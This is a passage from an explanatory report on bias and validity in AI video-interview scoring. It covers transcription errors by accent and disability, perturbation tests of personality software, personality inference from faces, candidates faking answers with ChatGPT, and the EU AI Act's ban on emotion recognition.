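| Second-language English speakers | HireVue's supplier, 2022 | 12% to 22%, depending on country of origin | Under 10% for speakers in the US |
| People who stutter | Whisper | 25% | 13% across ordinary speech collections |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing people | Several systems, 2024 | About 50% | About a tenth as high for other speakers |
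| Speakers of Jamaican Patois | Whisper Large | 89% | 30% for a smaller Whisper model trained on Patois |

The rows come from different recordings, so they don't show which group fares worst. The two figures in the stuttering row also come from different recordings, so stuttering may not explain the whole gap between them.

HireVue's transcription error rate was highest for speakers from China, at 22%. The company defended this by pointing out that a rival service's rate could reach 45% for the same group. It put the rate for human transcribers at 5% to 10%, but considered them too slow and expensive for millions of interviews.

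Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of recordings that the developers had not used for their own tests. In each collection, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight collections, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

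Picking the worst accent each time makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. The study also found that, for English speakers from Uganda whose first language was Nkore, the error rate in one collection was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with an earlier version of Whisper. If a vendor changes its recogniser, the results of its earlier fairness tests may therefore no longer hold.

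### Do the errors reach the scores?

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested this directly on two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the interviews by hand and with four automatic methods, then trained and tested scoring models on each type of transcript.

The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all the comparisons, which covered second-language status, race and gender. Their errors, however, caused no meaningful bias in the interview scores. They didn't noticeably change the gaps between groups or make the scores agree less well with human ratings for one group than for another.

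This is the best evidence on the question, and it is reassuring. A long answer contains many clues, so a model can still have enough information to assess it even if one word in five is lost. Wei's invented answer was short, and the errors affected its most important words.

But an average can hide serious errors for a few individuals, and the study didn't compare deaf people or people who stutter with other speakers. It also judged the software against ratings by people, who may themselves penalise accents.

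### An English interview answered in German

In 2021, the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested two AI interview products by answering in the wrong language (*We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, MIT Technology Review). She and her colleagues advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher, then set up a profile of the ideal candidate in each product.

Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. When she answered normally in English, it gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics and got 6 out of 9. She tried again and got another 6, so the score was consistent even though it did not measure her English.

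MyInterview, which scored the Big Five from video, produced a personality assessment from the same German text and rated her a 73% match for the job, in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript rendered the German as English words, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up."

Han Xu, a co-founder of Curious Thing, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had taken her personality traits from her voice, not from what she said. That is also a problem, because a candidate could then get a personality profile without giving a relevant answer. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation was not a fair, reliable or valid basis for hiring.

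One person's test of two products from 2021 shows that neither had an effective check for unusable input, but it can't show how often such failures happen or how current products would perform. A check for German is fairly easy to build, but an accent is harder to catch because most of the transcript may be correct.

### When every word is right

Perfect transcription would not remove every disadvantage, because people speaking a second language often have a smaller vocabulary, speak more slowly and pause more. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which learners used fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers.

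A scoring model can wrongly treat these habits as signs of personality traits. In the 2021 study of 30 models and Stevenor and colleagues' study of real applicants, long words, fast speech or long answers were associated with higher scores on some traits. If Maya speaks 150 words a minute and Wei speaks 110, Maya says 225 words in a 90-second answer and Wei says 165. A model that gives higher scores to answers with more words would score Wei lower even if both women described the same behaviour.

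Transcription errors can sometimes help a candidate. Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, so a model that uses only text may miss some of Wei's hesitations. A model that analyses her voice could still use her pauses. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that the recognisers it tested clearly separated second-language speakers from native speakers in their internal representations of speech. A personality model that uses these representations could therefore learn to score accents without anyone labelling them.

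An outside audit of HireVue in 2020 found that some answers contained too little for the software to score. HireVue then checked who gave these answers and found that minority candidates gave short replies, such as "I don't know", disproportionately often. Sheard argues that the company should have warned candidates about short answers or prompted them to say more.

Mike Hudy, HireVue's chief science officer, said in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that the company's assessments judge candidates only on job-related competencies and skills. Fluent English is a job-related skill for a call-centre worker, and an employer can test it openly, but it should not change a score labelled "conscientiousness".

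The best way to isolate the effect of language would be to have bilingual candidates answer the same questions in both languages and compare the software's scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues compared different people instead. Psychologists have made similar comparisons without automated scoring. In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues reported that Spanish–English bilinguals described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious on an English questionnaire than on a Spanish one. In 2010, Sylvia Chen and Michael Bond found that observers' ratings of Hong Kong bilinguals also varied with the language they were speaking. Some of the difference between a person's scores in two languages may therefore reflect a real change in behaviour. An employer who interviews a bilingual candidate only in English could still misjudge how she would behave in a job where she speaks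 Mandarin.

### Self-promotion, eye contact and enthusiasm

Interviews reward people who are comfortable praising themselves. Both generic questions in the AVI-Personality dataset invite self-praise. A candidate raised to think boasting is rude may say "we finished on time" about a project she led. A recruiter in Sheard's study worried that software would favour people who call an experience "awesome" or "fantastic" over equally keen people from cultures where plainer words like "good" are more usual.

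The meaning of eye contact also varies across cultures. In 2013, Hironori Akechi and colleagues found that Japanese participants rated a face looking straight at them as angrier and less approachable than Finnish participants did. A candidate who looks away out of politeness could get a lower score from a model trained on ratings by people who read this as a lack of confidence. In a recorded interview, a candidate looking at the question on the screen can also appear to be looking away.

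The emotions that candidates want to show also vary by culture. Lucy Zhang Bencharit and colleagues reported in 2019 that, when applying for a job, European Americans wanted to appear more excited and less calm than Hong Kong Chinese did. A model that scores smiles or lively voices may learn the American preference and apply it to everyone.

Cultural differences are averages, and many people don't follow the norms of the country they come from, so an employer should not correct for these differences by guessing a candidate's culture. A vendor can instead check whether its human ratings depend on who does the rating. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) did this with evaluators from two countries, using material from a company whose software grades video interviews on verbal and visual cues.

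### What a fair comparison between cultures requires

Comparing candidates from different groups fairly requires measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in each group. In a simple model, a person's score depends on the trait like this:

score = a + b × trait + error

The starting point, a, and the slope, b, of the line relating a trait to its score must be the same for every group. Suppose b is 0.8 for both British and Indian candidates, but a is 0.5 for British candidates and 0.1 for Indian candidates. Indian candidates will then score 0.4 points lower than equally conscientious British candidates. The ranking within each group can still be sound, but a shared ranking would be unfair.

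A difference in slope is harder to notice. Suppose that a is 1.7 and b is 0.4 for Indian candidates:

| True conscientiousness | British candidate's score | Indian candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

If the average candidate in both groups is a 3, the groups get the same average score and the test appears fair, but an employer who hires the top scorers will pass over the most conscientious Indian candidates.

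To test for invariance, a vendor would need large samples from each group and several separately scored questions for each trait. Another measure of the trait that works equally well in all groups would also help. A translated questionnaire may not qualify, because people tend to judge themselves against those around them.

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models consistently scored interview transcripts from 100 Indian jobseekers lower than those from 100 British jobseekers on hireability and related traits. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, but it should concern any employer that ranks candidates from both countries together.

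The main training data come from a narrow range of people. According to Sheard, HireVue trained its models on expert ratings of 30,000 interviews. Of these, 78% were with applicants from North America, 9% from Europe, 6% from Australia and New Zealand, and 5% from Asia. The data included no Indigenous Australians, though Australian employers use such tools. The AVI-Personality dataset excluded second-language speakers.

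Singhania and colleagues included many Indian jobseekers, but they tested how well scores agreed with a panel's ratings, not whether the scores meant the same thing across groups (invariance). Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their vendors about accents. The vendors assured them that the software handled accents well but gave no evidence.

### Disability

A vendor can collect more interviews from India, but it may never have enough recordings of people with a particular speech impairment, and two people with the same diagnosis can speak very differently. Employers therefore can't rely on better training data alone. They may have to change the interview or how they score it, and the right change depends on the disability.

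Autistic candidates may lose points for avoiding eye contact or speaking in an unusual tone. When the ACLU announced its complaint about Emotify, Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network said that employers routinely reject qualified autistic people over things like eye contact. In 2023, Christopher Whelpley and Cynthia May showed some raters videos of mock interviews and gave others only the transcripts. Non-autistic candidates got better ratings from the videos, but autistic candidates got better ratings from the transcripts.

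There is a strong argument for scoring only the words of candidates' answers, and for having raters label the training answers by reading them. If raters watch the videos, their dislike of someone's manner can affect the labels even when the system scores only words. Autistic candidates may also need more specific questions, because one like "How would your best friend describe you?" requires them to guess what the employer wants to know.

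Facial paralysis can prevent a person from smiling, so software that measures facial movement may score the condition as coldness or low extraversion. Human raters can also misjudge people with the condition. In 2014, Kathleen Bogart and colleagues found that people formed less favourable impressions of those with severe facial paralysis, but that impressions improved when the person's voice and gestures were expressive. Extra time would not help these candidates. The employer would have to use a model trained without facial data, because setting the facial measurements to zero in a model trained with them could produce the same result as a motionless face.

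People who stutter face both transcription errors and time limits. An answer that takes most people 90 seconds may take them longer, and a model that rewards length will penalise an answer the timer cuts off. An accommodation should remove the limit and provide an accurate transcript.

Human transcribers cannot always understand people with more severe speech impairments. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a recogniser built for one patient whose speech was very hard to understand. It identified 73% of the patient's test words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 57%. Its vocabulary had only 13 target words, so it is far from able to transcribe an interview. A candidate with similar speech may need to type the answers, and the vendor would then have to show that its scores mean the same thing for typed and spoken answers.

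Deaf candidates may need accurate captions to understand spoken questions, and the software may fail to transcribe their replies. A professional captioner solves only the first problem. A human transcript could help with the second if the candidate speaks and the transcriber understands them. If a candidate signs, the software would score the interpreter's choice of words. A trained person who understands the candidate's signing or speech may assess them better than any automated system.

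HireVue's option of a human rating could avoid several of these failures, but candidates have to know about it and trust that using it won't count against them.

Scores can also be biased when the transcript is accurate. Sheard cites research in which Google's BERT language model linked phrases about people with disabilities to negative words. HireVue's 2022 model was built on RoBERTa, a descendant of BERT, but the company trained it further, so the research doesn't prove that its scores were biased. A vendor can check for this bias by adding "I am deaf" to otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores.

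### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025, the ACLU filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a woman it calls D.K. She is Deaf and Pawnee, and speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for five tax seasons at Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and had received a bonus every year.

According to the complaint, Intuit already had reason to know that speech recognition could be inaccurate for her. In her first year, software that measured how closely employees followed a script gave her low scores because it misrecognised her words, so Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023, she warned the company's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

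The following spring, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview, and she requested professional human captioning. The company told her that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no option to do so. She used her browser's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes when the questions included complicated words. The interview had about a dozen video questions, most of them about how she would handle management situations.

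Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. A later email advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called that comment "deeply offensive".

Both companies reject the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

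If HireVue is right that there was no AI score, transcription errors could not have lowered it. The complaint's evidence on this point is indirect. The return address and generic wording of the feedback led D.K. to believe that HireVue's software had written it, and the complaint alleges only that the technology was "likely" to score her lower. The captioning allegation doesn't depend on whether software or a person judged her answers, because a lack of reliable captions for the questions would have put her at a disadvantage before she answered.

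Public Justice, one of the groups representing D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

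## Appearance, background and coached answers

An employer can check whether a score depends on something irrelevant without knowing anyone's true personality. To do this, the employer changes one thing unrelated to the trait, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the score changes. Engineers call this a perturbation test.

Suppose a vendor takes four recorded answers and edits a bookshelf into the background of each. These conscientiousness scores are invented:

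| Candidate | Plain wall | Bookshelf | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| D | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |

The words, voices and faces are identical in both versions, so the bookshelf caused the changes, if the software always gives the same file the same score. The average change is zero, so a vendor who reported only the average would find no problem. But an employer with two places would pick B and C if everyone had a plain wall behind them, and A and C if everyone had a bookshelf.

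Failing a perturbation test is more informative than passing one, because a program that gives everyone a 3 would pass any such test without measuring anything.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk ran this kind of test on Retorio's software, which scores the Big Five from video. *Blackbox Reporting* (Bayerischer Rundfunk, 2023) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same text and style each time. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. The team made several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time.

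Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable to AI* summarises the results:

| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Wearing a headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

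Changes to the sound had little effect, although Retorio said that its software analysed the voice too.

The digital edits are better evidence than the outfits. No actress can give exactly the same performance twice, so a slightly different smile could explain part of the effect of the glasses. The producers added the bookshelf to an existing recording, so differences in performance can't explain its effect.

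Retorio replied that its software takes such factors into account, as a normal job interview does. That is a plausible explanation, because the company trained the software on people's ratings of video clips, and people respond to glasses and bookshelves. But it is a poor defence of a product that Retorio's *AI video interview* advertises as a way to "de-bias your talent decisions".

One defence of scoring a candidate's background is that a room can be evidence about the person who lives in it. In 2002, Samuel Gosling and colleagues had strangers inspect people's bedrooms and rate the occupants. The ratings agreed with measures of the occupants' personalities moderately well for conscientiousness and very well for openness. But candidates in a video interview can choose what the camera shows, and those who know about this research can use a downloaded picture of a bookshelf as their background.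 Candidates who share a bedroom may have no choice about the background.

The test is five years old and doesn't show how Retorio's current software behaves. Retorio now describes its product as a training platform, though it still lists pre-screening applicants as a use.

The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Personality Machine*, a small public tool built by Cambridge students, lets users watch their Big Five scores change as they alter the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter. Euan Ong, one of the developers, told AIhub in *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) that such models often pick up spurious links between personality and image properties such as brightness. The students built a toy version of what they believed companies used, so it shows how the failure happens but does not measure how common it is in commercial products.

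### Attractiveness, dress and recording quality

Preferring people for their looks is called lookism, and *Lookism* (2024) argues that computer-vision researchers have studied it far less than bias by gender, race or age. Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues are an exception. For 710 mock interviews, they recorded each person's attractiveness, whether the person wore professional clothes, and the sound quality. They found "some instances of algorithmic bias" and singled out gender as an example, because the software often widened gaps in women's favour. Koutsoumpis's 2024 dissertation, *Multimodal personality assessment from audio, visual, and verbal features*, describes the algorithm as "relatively free of biases" overall. One likely reason is that its scores depended mainly on what people said.

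Human raters may also care less about the setting than the Retorio experiment suggests. Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, coded the clothing, tidiness, background and technical faults in 626 mock interviews and 523 real ones for competitive education programmes. Hiring managers or trained raters scored the interviews. Recording problems were rare and only modestly related to the scores. Backgrounds that revealed something personal, such as a protected characteristic, were very rare and unrelated to the scores. A standard rating procedure reduced differences between the sexes but no other bias.

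These results are reassuring about typical interviews. They are weaker evidence about candidates with a dark room and a bad camera, because there were so few of them. They also concern human raters, and a model can learn a link between backgrounds and ratings that no rater intended. If the tidy rooms in the training data mostly belonged to people who gave good answers, the model can learn to give higher scores to candidates with tidy rooms.

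Perturbation tests on newer models have found strong effects of attractiveness. *Beauty and the Bias*, published in 2025 by Aditya Gulati and colleagues, tested seven open multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on photographs of 462 people with and without a beauty filter. The 924 images came from Gulati (2025), a study of how such filters change people's ratings of traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. Attractiveness affected the models' decisions in 86% of the 91 scenarios on average, and the models usually attributed better qualities to the more attractive version. These results may not apply to current models that score video interviews, because newer models have replaced those seven, which had only a face in a still photograph to judge. An employer who gives a current multimodal model whole videos should run the same test before trusting the scores.

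Louis Hickman, who led the 2021 study of 30 models, argued in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* that automation can treat applicants equally regardless of glasses, gender, race or attractiveness. Software that scores only a transcript does treat applicants equally whether or not they wear glasses, but Retorio's software did not.

HireVue's *Beauty Bias* describes a way to check whether attractiveness indirectly affects candidates' scores. The company trained a neural network to predict how attractive people would find a face, used it only for research on bias, and promised never to deploy it for customers. If candidates the network rates as attractive score higher, the cause may still be unclear, because people who have always been treated warmly may give more confident answers.

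### Personality from a single photograph

Four finance researchers used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits from LinkedIn profile photographs, and called the results the "Photo Big 5" (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*). Their sample was 96,909 people, 70,593 of them men, who had graduated from 110 leading American MBA programmes since 2000 and started work in the United States.

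Another team built the software by training neural networks on photographs of volunteers who had also answered a personality questionnaire. In that team's tests, the software's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36. At that accuracy, it would correctly pick which of two random people scored higher on a trait in the questionnaire 54% to 62% of the time.

Guenzel and colleagues combined the five scores into an index of "desirable" personality, using the weights that best predicted each outcome. They then compared the top fifth of people on the index with the bottom fifth.

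| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay after the MBA | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| First pay, allowing for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photo | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
| The same, within the same occupation | 2.8% higher | 4.2% higher |
| Pay growth over five years | 2.2% higher | 2.4% higher |
| Time in the first job | 20% longer | 37% longer |

For comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates, after the same adjustments as in the second row, was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The revised paper, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), adds that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when their occupation matches those traits.

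These gaps are real, but they would be of little use in choosing between two candidates. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so a 4.3% difference in pay between them is about 1.5% per standard deviation of the index. The middle half of the men earned between about $89,000 and $179,000, which implies a standard deviation in pay of roughly 50%. Dividing 1.5 by 50 gives a correlation of about 0.03. Of two men picked at random, the one with the more "desirable" face would have the better-paid job about 51% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues say that the vast majority of the variation remains unexplained.

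The researchers also tested whether academic ability could explain the results, using records from several top programmes. Adding grades and admission-test scores hardly changed the pay gap, which was 22% for men. That figure is much less reliable than the ones in the table because they fitted the weights to the same people's pay, so even five random numbers per person would produce a gap. The gap from random numbers would be only about 1% in the full sample of men, but about 12% in a group of 700 men. This analysis drew on 1,100 graduates of both sexes.

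### Why a link with pay doesn't reveal character

If recruiters prefer men with strong jaws, those men will get better jobs whatever their personalities, and software that detects strong jaws will predict pay. An employer who buys that software to find good workers will be copying other employers' preference for strong jaws. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but they used another program's estimate of it, and recruiters may have preferences that have little to do with attractiveness.

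The measure of pay makes this problem worse. Guenzel and colleagues didn't have actual salaries, so they used a data company's estimates, which were based on details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The results therefore concern which jobs people got, not how well they did them.

The photograph may also have been taken after the person succeeded. The men finished their MBAs at about 30 but looked 34 in their profile pictures, and someone who has spent four years at a bank may have a better suit, a better haircut and a portrait that the bank paid for. The researchers could partly check this because they had student photographs of 273 people, taken about eight years earlier, and the two sets of scores were fairly similar. So the software detects something lasting about a person's face or the way they present it, which could be bone structure, family wealth or character.

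The trait scores also give reason for doubt. Among men, extraversion scored from photos correlated at 0.74 with openness and 0.70 with conscientiousness, so the three scores largely measured the same thing. Among women, extraversion and conscientiousness were unrelated, at 0.03. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness was −0.30 for men and 0.51 for women. The software uses separate networks for men and women, and these probably attached the same trait names to different visual patterns, since it is hard to believe that conscientious men are disagreeable while conscientious women are agreeable.

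There is some reason to think that faces and personality could be linked. Guenzel and colleagues cite research on genes and hormones that affect both, and on how people's reactions to a face can shape its owner's behaviour. They leave open which of these, if any, explains their results. As evidence that the traits inferred from photos reflect personality, they point out that these traits predict outcomes in much the same directions as traits measured by questionnaires. For example, higher photo conscientiousness was associated with attending a better-ranked school. The match is imperfect, though, because it was also associated with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women.

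### The physiognomy objection

Physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character, made ranking people by race and class seem scientific. Scientists have long since discredited it. Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth argue that some uses of AI in hiring are little better than "automated pseudoscience" in the same tradition, according to the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*.

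Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, dispute vendors' claims that they can remove race and gender from their systems and that doing so makes hiring fair. They argue that engineers can't delete race and gender as if they were separate facts about a person, because they affect how others interpret everything else about that person. They also argue that a hiring tool helps to create the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find. If past hires smiled in a certain way and the software scores that smile highly, the next group of hires will smile that way too, which will make the software seem accurate.

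Critics have made the same charge against the photo software. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, the 2020 paper that introduced it is one of about two dozen they have called "ML-laundered" junk science, meaning that machine learning makes an old error look respectable.

The usual answer is that an employer doesn't need a theory of character to use a score that predicts performance, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug that works before anyone knows how it works. A reviewer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution took roughly this view in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025). The reviewer was impressed by the paper despite being unable to describe in simple terms the five traits it drew from photos.

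This answer works only if the vendor gives up the trait names. Sales figures alone can support a vendor who says "we don't know what this measures, but it predicts sales", but calling the score "conscientiousness" is also a claim about character, which needs its own evidence. The drug comparison also assumes a trial that measures the right outcome, and the photo study had only job histories, which other employers' prejudices can influence.

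Even if the predictions were accurate, there would still be an ethical objection. Guenzel and colleagues describe judging people by their faces as statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", and say that their work is not an argument for using the technology in hiring. They expect that companies could program their systems to produce equal results for each race and gender, but it would still be hard to justify rejecting one white man instead of another because of his face. He can't easily change his face, and if he worked hard to become more reliable, the photograph might not show the improvement.

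### How people act when they expect software to judge them

Candidates can control their answers much more than their faces, and they change their answers when they think software is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive and emotional than those who expected a human, because they assumed an AI would value analysis.

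That guess could lower a candidate's score. If Maya is asked about joining a new team, she might describe how she studies the organisation chart and leave out how much she enjoys meeting people. Software trained to score extraversion would then have less evidence of it. She might also avoid words like "help" and "love", which raised agreeableness scores in Hickman and colleagues' models.

An earlier experiment by Markus Langer, Cornelius König and Victoria Hemsing (2020) found that people who expected automatic evaluation gave shorter answers and reported less deceptive self-presentation. Less deception is welcome, but shorter answers are a problem for the candidate because several models in this field give higher scores to people who say more.

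Deception is common in ordinary interviews too. Julia Levashina and Michael Campion reported in 2007 that more than 90% of student jobseekers faked to some degree, usually by exaggerating. Between 28% and 75% faked in ways closer to lying, depending on the type of deception.

Coaching is harder to classify. Todd Maurer and colleagues found that police officers and firefighters who attended coaching sessions did better in structured promotion interviews, although the most motivated candidates may have been the most likely to attend. A coach who tells Wei that the employer wants a specific example helps her show what she can do, but one who supplies the example helps her cheat. The transcript may look the same in both cases.

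### Answers written by a language model

A language model can now do the second coach's work in seconds. Damian Canagasuriam and Eden-Raye Lukacik tested this in *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?*, in which 245 people recorded an asynchronous video interview. Some answered unaided, some read ChatGPT's answers aloud word for word, and others gave ChatGPT their CV and adapted its answers.

Human raters gave both groups that used ChatGPT considerably higher ratings for content and overall performance than people who answered unaided. They rated the groups' delivery no better or worse, but the ChatGPT users seemed less honest to them.

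Software that scores only the transcript would be less likely to detect that a candidate's words are not their own. Leaving out the face and voice protects candidates from judgements about their glasses, accent and wallpaper, but it also removes some of the best clues, such as eyes moving along a line of text or the flat rhythm of reading aloud. Restoring those clues would again expose candidates to judgements about how they look and sound, since autistic candidates and people speaking a second language may also look away or sound rehearsed.

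AI-written answers also suit automated scoring, since a chatbot easily supplies the long words and long answers that earlier models rewarded. Newer scorers may also favour text written by their own underlying model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves to equally good ones written by people. In their simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. Spoken answers may not produce the same effect, but a vendor can easily check by having its scorer compare people's own answers with versions the model has rewritten.

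### Is an interview harder to fake than a questionnaire?

Without help from AI, a personality interview is probably harder to fake than a questionnaire. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on questionnaires for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that employers most obviously want. Chad Van Iddekinge, Patrick Raymark and Philip Roth (2005) had people respond either honestly or as if applying for a job, and found much less score inflation in a structured personality interview than in a questionnaire.

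But people scored those interviews, and no participant had a chatbot. Language models have since made questionnaires even easier to fake. Jane Phillips and Chet Robie showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could outdo students at producing an ideal personality profile for a job, even on a questionnaire that made it choose between equally flattering statements. Language models also remove most of the extra effort that an interview used to demand, because the candidate only has to read the answer aloud.

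Answers to open questions were harder to fake than tick-box answers, as vendors say, but that advantage has shrunk and may have disappeared when software scores only the transcript. A vendor could test this by repeating Van Iddekinge and colleagues' experiment with its own software and adding a group that uses a current language model. Follow-up questions, which AI interviewers now ask, may expose a candidate who can't add detail to a borrowed story, but they are less likely to expose one who is using a chatbot that receives the questions live.

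## European and British rules

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers a job candidate's emotions from the face or voice. Britain has no equivalent ban. The Act allows software that scores personality, but from December 2027 it will impose a long list of duties on the companies that sell and use it. Until then, candidates depend mostly on data protection law.

### The ban on inferring emotions

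Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act bases the ban on the weak science behind such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

The article doesn't mention job applicants, but in guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include the hiring process and lists emotion recognition during recruitment and probation as prohibited. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that the ban applies to employers as well as vendors, so an employer breaks the law by using a banned tool that someone else built.

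The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour obtained through technical processing. Facial expressions, voice, posture and typing rhythm all count, but written text does not. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from how hard and fast someone typed an email, but not software that infers it from the email's wording.

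Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, and neither does a visible expression by itself. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to infer that they are happy. Vendors can't avoid the ban by selling a score for an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Commission says the ban also covers software that infers students' interest and attention, so a hiring score for "enthusiasm" or "engagement" based on a candidate's face is probably illegal too.

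The medical and safety exceptions are narrow, and neither would cover an ordinary job interview. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices and help for employees with autism, but not software meant to detect burnout. The safety exception covers uses that protect life and health, but not property. An employer may monitor stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if there is a specific danger, but may not use the results to judge that person's work.

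The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach HR and can't affect the person's job. Some products, like Retorio's, are sold for both training and pre-screening. If such a product inferred emotions, that feature could be legal for training but banned for pre-screening.

The European Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

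### Four products compared

The table applies the Act to four kinds of hiring software, following the Commission's guidelines.

| What the software infers | Emotion ban | High-risk rules for recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion from the face | Banned | No help to the vendor, since the ban takes priority |
| Emotion from the voice | Banned | No help to the vendor, since the ban takes priority |
| Personality from the whole video | Probably legal if the software infers no emotions along the way, but disputed | Apply from December 2027 |
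| Personality from the transcript alone | Legal | Apply from December 2027 |

The argument for allowing personality scores from video is that Article 5(1)(f) of the Act mentions only emotions. The Act's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime explicitly mentions personality traits, so lawmakers could have included them in Article 5(1)(f) as well. That comparison has limits because the Act uses "personality traits" loosely, with examples that include a person's nationality, debts and type of car.

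Software that scores personality may infer emotions in the process, which could bring it under the ban. *EMMR*'s method explicitly lists emotional cues from the voice and face before it scores each trait. If a system instead calculates an extraversion score directly from muscle movements, without labelling any emotion, the argument that it is legal is stronger. The ban may therefore favour systems whose reasoning is harder to check.

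The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises care in deciding whether an inferred state counts as an emotion or intention. Emotional stability is hard to classify because it is a lasting tendency rather than a feeling, but software might score it by looking for signs of anxiety.

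SocialTalent's *Do the EU’s New AI Hiring Rules Ask More Than Good Interviewing* reports a stricter reading from EURES, the EU's job-search network, under which AI may not infer personality from face, voice or body language and then turn the result into a hiring decision. This would rule out the third product entirely, but it goes further than the text of Article 5(1)(f).

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled. The answer would affect software meant to detect from a candidate's face whether she plans to leave within a year.

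The most consequential dispute is over the word "biometric". Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission relies on the difference. But under the Act's introduction, the term should be read "in the light of" the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's condition, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban, because a system can detect a frown without being able to identify the person. The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail, since the ban would otherwise prohibit little.

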